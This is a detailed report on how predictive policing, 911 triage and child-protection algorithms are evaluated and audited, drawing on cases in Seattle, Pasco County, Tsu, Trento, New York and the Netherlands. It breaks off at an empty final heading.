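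In this invented example, Northside and Southside each have 100 offences a month, of which residents report 30. Each of the force's ten patrols records, on average, three more a month that nobody reported. In month 1 the force splits its patrols evenly, so the expected total is 45 recorded offences in each neighbourhood, but by chance the police record 47 in Northside and 43 in Southside. The tool predicts that each month will resemble the last, and the force sends eight patrols to the neighbourhood with the higher forecast.

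| Month | Patrols in Northside | Patrols in Southside | Recorded in Northside | Recorded in Southside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 47 | 43 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 54 | 36 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 54 | 36 |

Northside now appears to have 50% more crime than Southside, although the two actually have the same amount. Validating the tool against past records would not reveal the problem, because every month the tool picks the neighbourhood with more recorded crime.

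The severity of this problem depends on how the force uses the forecast. If it divided patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the gap would shrink each month, because residents report equal numbers of offences in both places. If the tool counted only the offences that patrols found, the gap would persist indefinitely. The example also assumes that patrols don't prevent any crime. If they deter offenders, they reduce actual crime in Northside, which counteracts the feedback.

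Predictions about people can create the same feedback loop. People on Chicago's first list were about 50% more likely than similar people to have an officer fill in a contact card about them. Later versions based scores partly on arrests, including those that never led to a conviction. More police attention could therefore lead to an arrest that raised someone's score, though neither the researchers nor the inspector general measured how often that happened.

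One remedy is to train the tool on calls from the public or victims' reports instead of arrests. In the example, both neighbourhoods would then have a forecast of 30. This works best for crimes such as burglary, where a victim has reason to call, and poorly for drug dealing or carrying a weapon, which police mostly discover themselves. People who distrust the police may not report crimes at all, while others may call about neighbours who have done nothing wrong. Patrols can also change how much people report. Officers in Shreveport believed residents gave them more tips once the extra patrols began.

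Another remedy is to hold out some areas, chosen at random, and police them as usual whatever the forecast predicts. Ratcliffe and colleagues reported HunchLab's accuracy only for the control districts because patrols could have affected crime elsewhere. Holding areas out keeps the forecast from directing patrols there, but it does not correct for older differences in policing or in residents' willingness to report crime. It also means withholding extra patrols from places where the force expects crime, which a chief may find hard to defend after a serious attack. Chicago's police refused to assign people to the list at random.

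### Measuring crime in one city

The most serious crimes are usually too rare to measure well in a short study. In a group of 426 people with three deaths, a programme that halved the risk would have changed the count by one or two. Officers know more precisely where to go when predictions cover smaller squares and shorter shifts, but this leaves fewer crimes to count. Adding districts or months would help, though staff and policies may change in the meantime.

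A further problem is *displacement*, in which offenders move to another place or time instead of giving up. Ratcliffe and colleagues cite interviews with more than 130 offenders about what they would do if two police cars passed in quick succession. 63% said they would go elsewhere or wait, and 23% said they would give up for the day. If burglars move from a patrolled district into a control district next door, the patrols look more effective than they are. The reverse can also happen, because offenders who don't know exactly where the patrols are may avoid the whole neighbourhood.

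The Philadelphia researchers included the blocks around each square in their counts, partly because officers had to drive through those blocks to patrol the square. Property crime in the marked car districts was also about 40% lower in the eight hours after each shift. This suggests that offenders did not simply wait for the patrols to end, but chance could explain this result too.

Police forces also rarely change one thing at a time. Chicago had a new police superintendent from 2011, was revising its gang strategy, and had introduced regular management reviews of crime figures. After the list appeared, the city had about four fewer homicides a month than expected from the earlier trend. Saunders and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the list had launched in each of the six months before it did, and found an even larger fall each time. Homicides were already declining, and anyone who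 simply compared the figures before and after the launch would have credited the list with the fall.

### Three reasons for finding no effect

CEBCP, a research centre that classifies policing studies, describes the Chicago evaluation in *Individuals* as rigorous with "No evidence of effect". It gives the Shreveport trial almost the same label in *Micro Places*. A study can find no effect because the forecast was inaccurate, because nobody did anything useful with an accurate forecast, or because the study was too small to tell, so these labels alone don't show that prediction doesn't work.

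| | Accuracy of the forecast | What officers did | Could the study detect an effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shreveport | Probabilities far too high; hot spots mostly familiar to officers | Varied by commander and declined over time | Only a very large one |
| Philadelphia | Flagged areas had about twice their share of property crime | Marked cars patrolled the areas for part of each shift | Only a very large one |
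| Chicago, version 1 | High relative risk, but three of 405 homicide victims listed | More contact, with little guidance on its purpose | Not for deaths |

Each explanation calls for a different response. If the forecast is inaccurate, the force should fix the model or drop it. If the forecast is good but officers don't know what to do with it, a better model will waste money. In Chicago, the institute had already produced four more versions of the model by the time the evaluation of the first showed that commanders needed guidance at least as much as better scores. If the study was too small, the force still doesn't know whether the tool works, and should be as reluctant to call it a failure as to call it a success.

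Some evidence is more favourable. Saunders and colleagues describe a field experiment in which software identified risky places better than crime analysts did, and patrols based on its forecasts reduced crime. The software's developers were among the experiment's authors, so an independent replication would be valuable. Ratcliffe and colleagues also cite a review in which reductions in crime or disorder were reported for 80% of police interventions at hot spots. That supports concentrating patrols in small areas, but a force can usually find those areas without a predictive model.

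### Testing models in use today

The Shreveport, Philadelphia and Chicago studies all began more than ten years ago, so they are weak evidence about the accuracy of newer models. West Midlands Police now uses in-house models, including one for vehicle theft. The ethics committee received a final report on that model in February 2023.

That model would be the easiest of the force's current tools to test in the field, because vehicle thefts are far more common than stabbings and most owners report them. Each month, the force could list the areas that the model ranks highly and a simple map of recent thefts does not, then randomly choose half of them for extra patrols. Comparing thefts in the two halves would show whether patrols guided by the model prevent crime. Thefts in the half without extra patrols would show whether the model finds risky places that the simple map misses.

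The stalking model would be much harder to test this way. High-harm crimes are rare, and the force could not reasonably withhold protection from a victim it believes to be in danger just to create a control group. It could run a silent trial for cases where officers would not otherwise see a score, or randomly vary which of two established forms of support people receive. Neither would measure the full effect of using the model, but both would provide evidence without withdrawing protection from anyone.

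## Incidents in emergency calls, policing and child protection

Few agencies will run a field experiment on their own tool. The public more often learns how a tool behaved from a reporter's questions, a lawsuit or a regulator's inquiry. The incidents revealed this way range from a breach of privacy law to the death of a child, and it is often hard to tell what the software contributed.

### Seattle's nurse line

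The Seattle Fire Department bought its tool from Corti and had it adapted to local calls. Corti is the Danish company whose cardiac arrest alerts made little measurable difference to dispatchers in the Copenhagen trial. Beekman (2026) reports in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, for The Seattle Times, that Corti first analysed Seattle calls before the pandemic, to test whether its software could detect cardiac arrest there. In 2019 the department agreed to share 911 calls to train Corti's model, and around the same time it rebuilt its call-taking process on custom Corti software. The department says it initially ran the AI only on completed calls, to check whether dispatchers had asked the right questions.

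In December 2023 the department switched on live prompts for dispatchers. The software analyses every 911 medical call and, when it classifies a problem as minor, displays a message suggesting that the dispatcher transfer the caller to a nurse line. Nurses in Texas answer that line for American Medical Response, the city's ambulance contractor, and can direct callers to telemedicine or a community clinic. Some callers still need an ambulance afterwards, but the city's usual limits on ambulance response times do not cover them, so they may wait for hours.

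Residents learned about the prompts on 14 June 2026, when The Seattle Times published Beekman's article. The department had confirmed the facts in late May, two months after the newspaper began asking. It pays Corti about $260,000 a year, but officials could not describe their current contracts with the company or explain how they measure the tool's success.

The department does have one figure on the prompts' effect. In 2024 its medical director, Michael Sayre, credited them with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line, which the department corrected to 32% in May 2026. Sayre had also hoped the prompts would even out how often different dispatchers used the line, but he told a symposium in 2025 that this had not happened. He also said there that the department had "validated that this AI system can work" and that the next step was to turn it on for more serious calls.

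The published figures do not support that conclusion, because transfers would rise whether the software picked out callers with minor problems or callers who urgently needed help. The Next Web's *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call* (2026) infers from the 32% rise that dispatchers follow the prompts more often than not, but the figure can't show that. Suppose dispatchers used to transfer 100 callers a week, and the software now suggests transferring another 200. If dispatchers agree in 32 of those cases, transfers rise by 32% even though dispatchers reject 84% of the new suggestions.

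The department told Beekman it had no figures on whether the AI improved outcomes for callers. To find out whether transfers are safe, it could follow up a random sample of transferred callers and count how many needed emergency care within a day. If it checked 300 and found none, it could be fairly confident that the true rate was below 1%, because at a rate of 1% there would be only about a one in 20 chance of finding no cases ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$).

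Nobody has shown that a prompt harmed anyone. News reports often mention Pamela Hogan, a retiree who called 911 in April 2022, 20 months before the live prompts began. A dispatcher sent her to the nurse line, and she waited more than ten hours for an ambulance. She never received care and was later found dead in her apartment. Her estate is suing the city. Her case shows how badly a transfer can go, and the contract terms that allowed her long wait still apply.

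The department and the company both reply that people make the decisions. Assistant Chief Chris Lombard told Beekman that the dispatcher has the final say and faces no penalty for ignoring a prompt. A Corti spokesperson said the software supports trained dispatchers and does not replace their judgement. The company also says it does not own Seattle's data and may not use it to train models for other customers. These are useful safeguards, but dispatchers can catch a bad suggestion only if they have a reason to doubt it. In the Swedish ambulance trial, dispatchers followed low-confidence advice about as often as high-confidence advice.

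### Whether the surveillance ordinance applied

Seattle already had a law that might have revealed the tool much earlier. Seattle City Council's *CB 118930* (2017) requires city departments to get the council's approval before they acquire surveillance technology. A department must first hold at least one community meeting and prepare a report on the technology's impact. The law defines "acquire" to include creating or developing a technology and accepting one as a donation, so it covers tools built in-house and free trials, which purchasing rules usually miss.

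The 2017 text defines surveillance as observing or analysing the movements, behaviour or actions of identifiable people in a way reasonably likely to raise concerns about civil liberties, racial equity or social justice. A surveillance technology is one "designed or primarily intended" for that purpose. The law exempts information that people provide knowingly and voluntarily, for example to receive a city service.

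Beekman reports that the city never assessed Corti's tool under this law. The department's reason may have been that the tool is not surveillance technology because it doesn't store audio or identify callers. The Next Web attributes this explanation to a spokesperson, citing GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, but GeekWire's article does not contain it. The Next Web also wrongly says that the tool had been running for 18 months, rather than 30. The explanation needs confirmation from the department.

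If this is the department's reasoning, it is a weak reading of the law. The definition covers analysing people's behaviour as well as recording it, so a tool can qualify without storing any audio. Emergency callers also normally give an address and often a name. A better argument would be that Corti designed the tool to sort medical calls, not to watch anyone. The department could also argue that callers volunteer the information, but the exemption applies only to people who provide information "knowingly", and callers did not know that software was analysing their speech. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Beekman that people in a medical emergency have no alternative to calling 911, which makes it harder to describe their participation as voluntary.

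The law also provides a way to settle such disputes. The city's executive branch must decide in writing whether a technology counts as surveillance, and a department may rely on that decision unless the council overrules it. The chief technology officer must send the council a list of these decisions every quarter. The council can designate a technology as surveillance at any time, so it could require a review of Corti's tool without waiting for a court.

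The same department's dispatch program, which recommends which vehicles to send based on the reported problem and the location, received more scrutiny. The city had classified it as a surveillance technology, and *Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (Garcia and Jones, 2022) examined its use for the city auditor. In September 2024 the city's technology department decided that the program did not meet the definition of a surveillance technology, and removed it from the list along with some binoculars and spotting scopes, according to *2023 Annual Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (Stepper, Alderson and Jones, 2024). For several months, the city had been auditing the dispatch program but not the one that analyses what callers say.

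Residents would at least have learned from a surveillance review that the tool existed. The review might not have shown whether the prompts were safe, because the law mainly covers privacy, civil liberties and unequal treatment. A department could answer questions about all three without checking what happened to the callers it transferred.

### The 2019 warning

In November 2026 Beekman reported that a city technology officer had warned the fire department in 2019 about the risk of unequal treatment (*Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls*, reprinted in The Daily Chronicle, 2026). The officer knew of research showing that AI could worsen bias, and she worried about its effect on life-or-death decisions. She recommended ways to reduce the risk, including a plan to share details with the public, but her recommendations apparently led to almost no action. FireRescue1's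 *Tech officer* (2026) adds that her memo covered bias based on accents, disabilities and race.

Software that processes speech doesn't work equally well for everyone. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a newsletter that the linguist Emily Bender co-writes, points out that a city cannot know whether such a tool works for its callers without testing it on the range of accents, ages and disabilities among them. For example, the software might mishear a caller with a strong accent who says "can't breathe", and suggest the nurse line.

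In Seattle's version, a message can appear based on the caller's words, pace and tone, Fire Chief Harold Scoggins told the city council, according to EMS1. The version in the Copenhagen trial used only the words. Pace and tone might help to identify a caller who is struggling to breathe, but they also vary with a person's first language, age and disabilities. A stroke can slow or slur speech, so a model that responds to pace could make errors with some of the patients who most need an ambulance.

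The memo shows that the department had good reason to test the tool for bias before December 2023. It is not evidence that the tool is biased, and nobody appears to have published such a test. The test would look at callers who turned out to need an ambulance and compare how often the software had suggested the nurse line for different groups. An overall accuracy figure could hide a serious problem for a small group of callers.

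### Seattle's response

The department promised Beekman it would be open about its use of AI in future, and it has started doing so with a different Corti product. Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) describes a pilot of at least six months in which an app transcribes conversations between ambulance crews and patients. Crews tell patients about the app before using it, and patients can refuse. A crew member corrects the transcript, then checks the app's summary before copying anything into the medical record.

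This process is much better than the one callers got in 2023, but it is still weak on testing. The city's form asks the department to include metrics for its analysis. The department gave none and wrote that it would work with Corti on any analysis, which gives the company a part in judging its own product. The department could count the errors that crews correct and separately check a sample of finished records for errors the crews missed.

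The city council questioned Scoggins about the 911 prompts in September 2026. KIRO 7's *Humans must be in the loop* (2026) reports that the chief defended the tool as a response to rapidly rising calls and limited vehicles. He also acknowledged a gap in oversight, because the department was not tracking the calls it diverted. No one in the department currently follows what happens when a diverted caller speaks to a nurse and perhaps waits for an ambulance. Councilmember Rob Saka said that humans must stay involved "end to end in the journey".

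Seattle officials were considering whether to track ambulance waits, according to FireRescue1's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (2026). Tracking them would be worthwhile whether or not the city uses AI. The mayor's office has promised a framework for reassessing AI tools the city has already authorised. After the memo became public in November, experts called on the fire department to suspend the prompts until it had completed a public evaluation. Their call suggests that the prompts were still in use.

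The promised framework will matter most if the department extends the prompts to more serious calls, as Sayre proposed. The Urbanist, a local news site, reports that Seattle's AI policy requires staff to work through racial equity questions before they use AI in a new way. This extension would presumably count as a new use, so if the department follows the policy, it would have to answer the questions that the technology officer raised in 2019.

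### New Orleans and Portland

New Orleans also uses automation on emergency calls, but the system it bought screens callers only when call-takers are busy and the caller is near a crash that somebody has already reported. Headlines implying that AI has taken over the city's 911 service are false. The system addresses the common problem of dozens of drivers reporting the same crash and delaying a call about a heart attack.

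The system takes calls from up to 200 metres away, an area of about an eighth of a square kilometre that can contain several hundred people in a dense neighbourhood. One of them might be calling about a stabbing, a second crash or a passenger who has just stopped breathing. The system has to recognise that the call is about something new and pass it to a human. It could fail to do this if the caller is panicking, speaks little English or hangs up on hearing an automated voice.

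No public evidence shows that this has harmed anyone in New Orleans. To let residents judge the risk, the city could publish how many calls the system ended without a human, how many callers hung up, and how many of those calls turned out to concern a different emergency. Staff could estimate the last figure by listening to a random sample of recordings. Callers in New Orleans can usually tell when they have reached an automated system, but callers in Seattle speak to a human and have no way of knowing that software is also analysing the call.

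Portland, Oregon, abandoned an AI tool for non-emergency calls that also appears to have come from a vendor. Incident lists rarely include such decisions. An agency that drops a tool because it doesn't work well enough may have prevented an incident, and other agencies would benefit from knowing why it did so.

### Pasco County's list of likely offenders

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, built its own tool to score residents on how likely it thought they were to break the law. The tool was part of a programme that began in 2011 under Sheriff Chris Nocco, and its formula was simple enough to run in a spreadsheet. People received points for arrests and for being suspects in a case, even if prosecutors had dropped the charges. Missing a court date raised the score, as did appearing in several police reports, even as a witness or a victim. Analysts then reviewed the people with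 the highest scores and chose whom to target.

Deputies repeatedly went to the homes of people on the list, often without a warrant or evidence of a particular crime. The Tampa Bay Times exposed the programme in September 2020, after examining the office's records and interviewing former deputies and targeted families. It found that the programme had affected almost 1,000 people in five years, at least a tenth of them under 18. Deputies sometimes came late at night, and they wrote tickets for overgrown grass and missing house numbers. They visited one 15-year-old boy's home at least 21 times in about five months.

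The sheriff's office defended the programme and credited it with reducing property crime. The newspaper found that property crime had fallen by similar amounts in neighbouring areas, so the decline was poor evidence for the programme. In a second investigation, the newspaper reported that the office also kept a list of schoolchildren it thought might become criminals, based partly on their grades, attendance and history of abuse. Neither the children nor their parents knew about the list.

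In 2021 four residents sued the sheriff in federal court with help from the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm. The sheriff's office told the court in 2023 that it had ended the programme. The case settled in December 2024, shortly before trial. The office paid $105,000 and admitted violating the residents' constitutional rights, including their protection against unreasonable searches and their right to due process.

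This is the clearest case of harm in this section, and it had little to do with the accuracy of the scores. Repeated visits without a warrant would have been unlawful even if every person on the list had gone on to commit a crime. The formula could have done very well in a test on past records. To find the harm, an outside reviewer would have needed to ask what deputies did with the list, which the office's own records of its visits showed.

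As with Chicago's later scores, acting on the formula's scores could also raise them, because a visit could lead to a ticket, an arrest or another police report, and some of these added to the person's score.

### A child's death in Tsu

In May 2023 a four-year-old girl died in Tsu, in Mie Prefecture, Japan, and police later arrested her mother. The local child guidance centre, a public office that investigates abuse and can take children into temporary custody, had received a report in February 2022 that the girl had bruises. Staff entered details of the case into an AI tool, which rated the need to take her into custody at 39%. They left her at home, partly because her mother seemed willing to accept guidance.

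The prefecture's child guidance centres had used the tool since 2020. The prefecture had built it with the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. Japanese newspapers reported the 39% figure in July 2023, after the arrest. The prefecture replied that staff had treated the figure as one piece of information and had made the decision themselves. A panel of outside experts reviewed how officials had handled the case, as is usual after such a death in Japan.

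Some of the most serious failures came after staff had seen the score. The girl stopped going to nursery in the summer of 2022, and staff did not see her in person for most of a year. A score from February could not have shown what was happening to her the following winter. Staff might have found out if they had visited her, or if a rule had required them to reopen a case when a child stopped attending nursery.

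It is also unclear how staff should have interpreted "39%". The tool drew on records of past cases. If it estimated how often staff had taken children into custody in similar cases, it was predicting staff behaviour rather than the danger to the child. A model trained on past decisions will treat a child whom staff wrongly left at home as one who didn't need custody. The Most Serious Violence model in England had a similar weakness, because it learned from police charges, not offences.

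Even as an estimate of danger, 39% is not reassuring. A parent told that a child had a 39% chance of needing protection would want someone to act immediately, but an official used to seeing figures of 80% or 90% might regard it as low. A centre that uses such a tool needs to decide in advance what staff must do at each score level, and to make clear that they must never dismiss a warning sign such as bruising because the score is low.

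Nobody has shown that the score caused the death. Staff might have made the same decision without the tool, since they also relied on the mother's apparent cooperation. But the score may also have made them more comfortable with a decision they were already leaning towards. An official who says a score was only for reference may be sincere and still have been influenced by it.

Japan's national government later tested a similar tool before putting it into use. In March 2025 the Yomiuri Shimbun reported that the Children and Families Agency had shelved the tool after spending about ¥1 billion on it. Experienced officials had checked its scores for 100 past cases and found about 60 of the scores questionable, including some that were far too low.

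### Trento's microphones

In the northern Italian city of Trento, a regulator acted while the tools were still research projects. The city took part in two EU-funded projects with research partners, so both count as built with a partner. Marvel used video from street cameras and sound from microphones to develop software that could detect threats to public safety. Protector used camera footage and hostile comments from Twitter and YouTube to assess risks to places of worship.

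Italy's data protection authority investigated the projects on its own initiative. In January 2024 it fined the city €50,000 and ordered it to delete the data. The authority found that the city had no adequate legal basis for collecting the data and had not properly anonymised them before sharing them with its partners. The city had also given residents incomplete information and had not properly assessed the risks to them before it started.

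Trento had believed its anonymisation was good enough. After the decision, the city said it might appeal and argued that current law was inadequate for research using AI to analyse large amounts of data. Reuters described Trento as the first local authority in Italy to be fined over its use of AI. The harm was that people walking through the city could have their conversations recorded for a purpose they didn't know about. The regulator did not identify a particular person who had suffered as a result.

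The decision concerned privacy law and did not address whether the software could detect a threat. It is still relevant to agencies that want to test their tools properly, because even a silent trial on live calls or camera footage uses personal data, and calling the trial research does not give it a legal basis. Trento would have been better off consulting the authority before turning on the microphones.

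### What incidents can and cannot show

| Case | Origin | How the public found out | Harm to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | Bought and fitted locally | A newspaper investigation | None shown; the department does not track diverted calls |
| Pasco County | Built in-house | A newspaper investigation | Yes; the sheriff's office admitted violating people's rights |
| Tsu | Built with a partner | Press reports after an arrest | A child died; the score's role is unknown |
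| Trento | Built with a partner | A regulator's decision | Breach of privacy; no individual injury shown |

Incidents are good evidence that a particular kind of failure is possible. Since 2020, for example, it has been clear that a sheriff's office might use a risk score to justify ticketing a family over its lawn. Incidents can also reveal weak oversight even if the tool works well. Seattle's prompts may be accurate, but the department ran them for two and a half years without collecting the information it would need to check.

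These incidents are poor evidence of how often tools fail, because they don't show how often the tools were used. A list of incidents would make two dispatch tools with five known mistakes each look the same, even if one had handled 500 calls and the other 500,000. Seattle hasn't published how many prompts its dispatchers receive. The number of agencies that use such tools is also uncertain, so nobody can calculate what share of them have had a serious incident.

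The known cases are also a biased sample. Beekman was already investigating Seattle's ambulance service when the questions about AI began, and the Tampa Bay Times assigned reporters to Pasco County for months. A county without a local newspaper could run the same software without anyone recording it. Journalists look for cases with a victim or a secret. They are less likely to notice a tool that makes every ambulance a minute late, although it could cause more harm in total.

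Incident databases inherit these problems and can add new ones. OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026) is an entry in an incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Its AI-written summary states that the tool contributed to delayed responses and at least one wrongful death lawsuit. Hogan died before the live prompts began, so the link to the lawsuit is wrong, and nobody has shown that the prompts delayed a response. The monitor carries a warning that its entries are not the OECD's official views, but a researcher who only counted entries would record Seattle as a case of physical harm.

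The cause of an incident is especially hard to establish when a person made the final decision, because the investigator needs to know what that person would have done without the tool. A randomised trial can measure the tool's effect on decisions across a group of cases, but an investigator looking into one incident has no comparison case.

Seattle's figures are little help in determining whether the prompts caused a particular caller to be transferred. If the prompts caused the entire 32% rise in transfers, about a quarter of the callers now transferred (32 of every 132) would previously have stayed in the emergency system. Even then, a caller who came to harm after a transfer would probably have been transferred without the prompts. The prompts may well account for less than a quarter of transfers, because Scoggins says the number of calls has been rising rapidly, which would increase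 transfers even without AI.

Good records would reduce the uncertainty. If the software stored each prompt with the time, and the dispatcher recorded her own choice before the prompt appeared, an investigator could see whether she had changed her mind. Recording her choice first on every call would slow dispatch, but a service could do it for a small random sample. For all other calls, an investigator could at least use the stored prompts to check whether the dispatcher had received advice, and what it was.

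## Official audits and local review panels

Official auditors can ask for records before anything has gone wrong, while incident investigators have to work with whatever records the agency kept. Auditors who work for a city, a state or a national parliament can usually demand documents, interview staff and expect a written reply to their findings. Researchers and journalists mostly have to get permission or keep asking. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent two years pursuing the training data, model file and code for one scoring system in Rotterdam.

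Auditors usually can't switch a tool off, so they rely on publicity and on politicians who read their reports. Most auditors check some or all of six things.

| What auditors check | Typical question | What a good answer can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Which AI tools does the agency use? | Tools that staff never declared |
| Ownership | Who is responsible for each tool? | Whether that person ever looks at the results |
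| Policy | What may staff use the tool for? | What staff do when they are busy |
| Data | Where did the training records come from? | Whether the records reflect crime or police patrols |
| Testing | Did anyone measure the errors? | Whether the test resembled real use |
| Access | Who can open or change the tool and its data? | Mistakes by people who have permission |

An auditor can deal with most of these by reading documents and talking to people. Testing is harder to audit this way, because a file can show that a test took place without showing that the tool works.

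### Fort Worth and New York

Internal auditors in Fort Worth, Texas, found almost nothing wrong when they examined the city's use of AI for its *Artificial Intelligence Audit* (2026). They read the city's policies, surveyed 27 departments, interviewed staff and watched employees produce documents with AI. Eighteen departments used AI, five did not, and four did not respond. Much of the use was routine, such as drafting memos and job descriptions with ChatGPT.

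The emergency management department had more at stake because it used AI to transcribe, summarise and translate 911 calls, and to separate non-emergency calls from emergencies. The city's list of tools includes Prepared Assist, which apparently comes from the same vendor as the product Chula Vista added to its Axon contract.

The auditors found no breaches of city policy and concluded that staff check AI output for accuracy. They relied on interviews, documents and demonstrations, and employees are likely to check their work carefully while an auditor watches. They reported no error rate for any tool, including the one that sorts 911 calls. The audit met its stated aims of reviewing the city's procedures and its use of AI, but a council member who reads that it found no breaches could easily conclude that the tools work.

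The auditors saw nobody using AI with protected personal or health information in the departments they sampled. This finding can't be extended to emergency calls because, as the auditors also note, the police and emergency management departments handle such information in their work and both use an AI platform designed for 911 centres.

The auditors suggested more training and communication with staff. They also noticed that employees could still open the 2023 AI policy in February 2026, two months after the city had replaced it. The city's new AI board and review committee both met for the first time that month.

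New York's auditors were much more critical. In 2023 the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, published an audit of how New York City governed AI between January 2019 and November 2022. It covered four agencies, including the police and the Administration for Children's Services. According to City & State's *State comptroller* (2023), DiNapoli concluded that the city lacked "an effective AI governance framework". The police had not set a threshold for acceptable accuracy.

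The children's agency was using a Severe Harm Predictive Model, which VICE describes as an in-house system for choosing which child abuse and neglect cases get a quality assurance review. New York City's directory of algorithmic tools dates its use from May 2018. If the model scores a dangerous case too low, the case may not get a review that could have caught a caseworker's mistake. The state's audit covered rules and responsibilities and did not measure how often this happens.

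When DiNapoli's office followed up in 2026, the city had only partially implemented each of the three recommendations from 2023, according to Smart Cities Dive. The city still had to set requirements for approving AI tools and procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) adds that the city had no complete inventory, that agencies reported their own tools, and that some risk assessments were voluntary.

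The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of algorithmic tools. That could mean agencies are disclosing more tools or using more of them. City law also required a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to evaluate tools and take complaints from the public. The budget includes six posts for it, but by late August the city had announced nothing further about the office's work.

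The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation*, from December 2025, covers MyCity, a public services website on which the city had spent $100 million. According to the audit, the site's chatbot "appears to be unable to provide accurate or consistent information". Auditors can investigate this sort of problem without the code by asking a chatbot the same question ten times and comparing the answers with the city's rules.

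### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, the national auditor, examined nine algorithms already in use and found that three met all its basic requirements (*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*, 2022). According to the full Dutch text, *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the auditors deliberately picked algorithms with a large effect on people and a high chance of misuse, so the result does not show that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms are deficient.

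The auditors scored each algorithm on governance, data and model, privacy, and IT management, and considered ethical questions in all four areas. One of the six that failed was the police's Criminality Anticipation System, which forecast where and when the risk of incidents was high. It was the only learning algorithm in the sample, and the police did not check it for bias. Six of the nine organisations didn't know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

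The police system failed its audit because a check was missing. The auditors did not show that its forecasts were biased or inaccurate, and they didn't need to, since it was the police's job to find out. The result is easy to misquote as showing either that the forecasts were flawed or that they were sound.

The government accepted the findings in general terms and said in its reply that the organisations had started work on the problems (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2022). Later that year, the justice minister objected in an answer to parliament that the auditors had judged the police's privacy measures against the EU's general data protection law, although a separate Dutch law governs police data (Tweede Kamer, 2022). The objection seems fair for the privacy score but has no bearing on the missing bias check.

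The police have since dropped the system, after about ten years. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)* (2026), a set of written answers to a member of parliament, the minister explained that the system's exact operational value was unclear, its criteria no longer met current standards, and fixing it would have taken more effort than it was worth. The minister also said the police had received no reports of actual discrimination. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because residents could hardly have known that a forecast had brought a patrol to their street.

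It is hard to say how much the audit contributed to the police's tighter review of algorithms, which began more than two years later, about 18 months before the minister's answer in March 2026. The police now test their high-risk systems, including older ones, through an internal process and publish some of the results in the national Algorithm Register.

The Netherlands Court of Audit later counted AI systems across 70 national bodies. *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) lists 433, of which the police had 23, more than any other organisation. Only 5% were in the public register. For more than half the systems, the organisations said they had not weighed the benefits against the risks. The auditors also saw an incentive for organisations to classify their own systems as low risk, which is a reason to be cautious about any law that lets them do so.

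### An inspectorate that did its own calculations

The Dutch justice inspectorate examined the probation service, which had used a formula called OxRec since 2018 to estimate whether a suspect or convicted person will reoffend (Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* (2026)). The estimates feed into reports that judges use when sentencing and deciding on early release. The formula relied on old data about Swedish prisoners, so OxRec is closest to a tool "bought and fitted locally", although it was fitted poorly.

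The inspectors found that the probation service had swapped two formulas, using the one for convicted people on suspects and vice versa. It had also handled drug use incorrectly and left out serious psychological problems. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026) calculates that the swap made the risk assessment wrong in about a quarter of recommendations. Dutch News' *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reports that the system had an error rate of 20% and was used in about 44,000 cases a year. At either error rate, roughly 10,000 assessments a year would be wrong, most of them underestimating the risk.

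These calculations presumably compare the scores people received with the scores they should have received. They do not show how well the correct formula would have predicted reoffending in the Netherlands. But they did expose a fault that no policy review would have found. The service could have caught it in 2018 by working through a few cases by hand. Researchers had warned the justice ministry about OxRec in 2020, but their concern was that its use of postcodes could lead to ethnic profiling.

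The service has stopped using its risk algorithms while it reviews them. Its director, Jessica Westerik, could not rule out that people had left jail too early or served longer sentences because of the errors, but thought it very unlikely.

Rotterdam's city auditor did less to inform the public about accuracy. In 2021 it warned about a model the city used to score people's risk of welfare fraud. According to Compact, a Dutch magazine on IT and auditing, the auditor's concerns included inputs such as gender and residential area. Once Lighthouse Reports had the code and data, it could examine every input and measure how the model treated different groups. A city auditor is better placed to request the same files, and could do so for a score that ranks families or patients.

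Sometimes an agency has no files to give auditors. Chicago's police never received the algorithm behind their list of people at risk, so the department had no copy for the city's inspector general to rerun.

### Review before use in the West Midlands

Those auditors examined tools that agencies had already adopted. West Midlands Police also submits its in-house models to a panel, which may see them at the idea stage. In 2020, the panel advised rejecting the Most Serious Violence model after its developers had reported a coding flaw.

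*Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes how the panel works. It includes academics in law, computer science and ethics, lay members, and representatives of the force, other police bodies and the Police and Crime Commissioner. The panel meets in private every three months, and the commissioner's office publishes most of the papers and minutes. Analysts from the force's Data Analytics Lab present each project, sometimes with the senior officer responsible for it. The members then advise approval, approval with minor or major amendments, or rejection, or they ask for more information.

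The chief constable and the commissioner can ignore that advice. The panel has no budget or powers of its own, and its members are volunteers.

The study was part of BRAID, a publicly funded British research programme on responsible AI. Over six months, the researchers interviewed ten panel members, six people from the police and the lab, and ten representatives of community groups. They also read the minutes and examined two of the lab's tools. They could not examine a third, which the force used to check for offending among its own workforce, because it was confidential and they did not have time to get security vetting. An auditor with a legal right of access might have been able to examine it.

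Marion Oswald, who led the study, chairs the panel, and another researcher is a member. Colleagues with no such connection chose the interviewees from the panel and the police and analysed what they said. This reduces the conflict of interest, but people may still hesitate to criticise a panel in a study led by its chair.

### Advice given and advice followed

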